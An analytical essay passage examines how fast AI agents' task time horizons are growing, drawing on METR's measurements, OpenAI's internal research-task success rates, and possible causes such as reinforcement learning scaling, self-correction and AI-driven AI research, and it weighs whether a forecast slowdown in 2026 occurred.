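Progress is weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this kind from METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard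 Epoch expects of its employees.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do the jobs its own researchers give them. For its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once.

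OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

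The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

If the risk of failure per minute had been constant, the success rate on the longer tasks would have been 21% in October and 5% in March, but the actual rates were 35% and 13%. The most likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI's tasks, like METR's, vary widely in difficulty even when they are the same length.

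The same figures allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. A curve through the two October rates, taking 3 and 6 hours as the middle of each range, crosses 50% at about 2.3 hours. For March, the crossing is at 37 minutes with the Weibull curve or 54 minutes with METR's type of curve. The horizon on OpenAI's tasks thus doubled every 3.7 to 5 months. Two points per curve is very little data, but the result suggests that agents improved on real research work about as fast as on METR's tasks, starting from a horizon less than a tenth as long.

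Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasises how much shorter time horizons are on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's. He took the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and converted them into the time horizons they would imply on METR's tasks at 80% success. These were 33 times as long as the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the 80% horizon Google reported on its own tasks. For the best models in September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, but the horizon on OpenAI's tasks was about 12 minutes. He also finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

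The 12-minute figure is plausible because the curves through OpenAI's October figures cross 80% between 10 and 17 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is less certain because it was converted from other benchmarks, not measured.

An 80% threshold also makes the gap look larger if some of the researchers' requests are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If one request in ten can't be completed as stated, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 56% of them to reach 50%. Even so, a developer who wants to leave an agent alone for a day shouldn't rely on METR's figure. Real research code often depends on knowledge that isn't written down in the task, and many failures may come from that missing knowledge rather than from the task's length.

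### Explanations for the growth

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a 27-fold increase in time horizon requires a 27-fold reduction in the rate of lasting errors. An agent that made a lasting error on 1% of its steps would have to reduce that to about 0.04%. It could make fewer errors or repair more of them, and several changes since 2024 plausibly contributed to each.

Agents reached longer tasks partly because base models improved. A model that knows more about a programming language makes fewer mistakes in it, and under the *p*ᵀ formula a small gain in step accuracy produces a large gain in the length of task it can complete. This effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed at the same time. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that over the past year developers had greatly scaled up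 reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4. He had seen reasonable arguments that this could push METR's time horizon to eight hours by then, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 18 minutes. The doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135, but he saw no very large jumps. That pattern fits many modest improvements better than a single breakthrough.

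The evidence that thinking lengthened horizons is somewhat more direct. Thinking also protected models from their own earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. On *WeirdML*, the thinking model o1-preview had a horizon of 6.2 hours in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier without that ability, had a horizon of 1.9 hours. That is a 3.3-fold difference, while three months of growth at the benchmark's usual rate would have multiplied the horizon by about 1.5. But the two models came from different companies, and both estimates have wide margins of error.

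The effect of self-correction is harder to measure, because no published series shows whether the strongest models now repair a larger share of their errors than the 56.8% in *When to Intervene?*. Raising that share to 90% would make the tasks an agent can complete about four times as long, so better self-correction could explain a good part of the growth in task length even if agents make mistakes as often as before.

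Some skill must also have carried over from shorter tasks. If developers mostly don't train agents on tasks that take people over ten hours, as Foody said, models with a 27-hour horizon succeed about half the time on tasks nearly three times as long as most they practised on. This evidence is indirect, because developers may build longer tasks themselves without telling their suppliers, but it fits the mathematics experiments in which training on chains of four problems helped with chains of eight.

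More spending on reinforcement learning could explain why progress sped up when it did. METR's doubling time was about 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, when developers began to scale up this kind of training. Agents have also improved most in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so provide the score that reinforcement learning needs. However, models can also check their own work more easily in those fields, so better self-correction would explain this pattern equally well.

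The harness probably explains less of METR's trend. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it ran five models under both the old and the new system on the same tasks:

| Model | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
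| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The largest change was about a third in either direction, partly due to chance, which is tiny compared with the 27-fold growth. But METR didn't design the comparison to measure how much a much better harness could help, and nearly all the tasks it used were shorter than those where compaction and sub-agents matter most. In Nie and colleagues' table workflows, changing what the harness displayed was enough to make the longest tasks solvable. A harness may therefore be indispensable for tasks of several days even if it contributes little to progress on hour-long tasks.

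These causes also multiply one another's effects, so assigning each a percentage of the growth would be misleading even with complete data. A model that makes half as many errors and corrects twice as large a share of them can work for far longer than either change alone would allow. It also succeeds more often in training, which gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from.

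### What developers disclose about long training

Reports on long rollouts from developers of open models show that some long-task skill comes from training on long tasks. Alibaba raised Qwen 3.8's score by six points by training it on library-building jobs, and the developers of GLM-5.2 and Solar Open 2 adapted their training methods to long rollouts. None of these developers would have made this effort if short tasks were enough.

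The same reports also help explain why the compute needed stayed manageable. In Cotra's formula, the number of samples rises with model size. Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, so even one long rollout for every thousand parameters would have required 2.4 billion rollouts. By the estimate above, the run used about 25,000, with some 17 billion tokens in total. Pretraining a large model takes tens of trillions of tokens, so the long rollouts added well under 1% to the text the model learned from.

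Nearly all of the model's knowledge came from predicting the next token, where the effective horizon is about as short as it can be. Long tasks added to the expense only in the last stage, which taught the model to use what it already knew over many steps. The second premise can therefore be true for each sample without making training as a whole expensive. This is probably the most important flaw in the argument, though we can't tell from one run that gained six points how many long rollouts it would take to build a 27-hour agent from a much weaker one.

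The strongest agents come from closed laboratories, which disclose much less. OpenAI's September report gives the percentage drop in chips allocated to reinforcement learning on its Astra models in the week after new security restrictions. It does not give the length of the rollouts, how many the company ran, or what share of its computing power they used.

METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors would most like to know things such as whether the best agents' abilities come more from long rollouts or from better base models.

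### The slowdown forecast for 2026

Early in 2026, some observers predicted that growth in time horizons would soon slow. Time horizons were then doubling about every three and a half months, and they attributed much of this speed to the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had started with a tiny share of computing power, so developers could scale it up many times over without spending much more in total. Once it took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as total computing power. The observers expected doubling times to lengthen during 2026 and return to about seven months by the end of the year or in 2027.

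The 240-fold increase in the example above shows how this would work. Once reinforcement learning's share of computing power reaches 30%, developers can raise it at most about threefold. From then on, if total computing power grows three- to fourfold a year, the amount used for reinforcement learning grows at the same rate. If the computing power needed for training is proportional to task length, task length would then double every six to eight months.

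By November 2026, the expected slowdown had not happened. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the one the observers started from and about half the one they expected. The figures from OpenAI's research tasks doubled every 3.7 to 5 months between March and October, which also suggests faster growth than forecast.

A cruder comparison counts slightly less against the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 17 hours a year later, and doubling every three and a half months to about 57. The best public models reached 27 hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of about five months. But the tasks had changed in the meantime, and the margin of error for Opus 4.5 alone is wide enough to allow a doubling time of seven months, or one almost as short as three and a half.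 METR's fitted trend is better evidence, although a trend fitted over many months is slow to reflect a recent change.

The reasoning behind the forecast may still be sound. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of computing power now goes to reinforcement learning, so the condition for the slowdown may not hold yet. Developers may also have found ways to get more from each rollout, as QwenGyre did on a small scale by making better use of idle chips.

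Another possibility is that progress now comes from a new source, AI systems doing AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion, so outsiders can't check them (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came instead from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example.

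The two accounts lead to different expectations for 2027. If growth is still fast mainly because of reinforcement learning, it should slow once reinforcement learning's share of computing power stops rising. If agents now do enough of the research to keep up the pace, growth may not slow at all, and their ability to work on long tasks would be one of the reasons.
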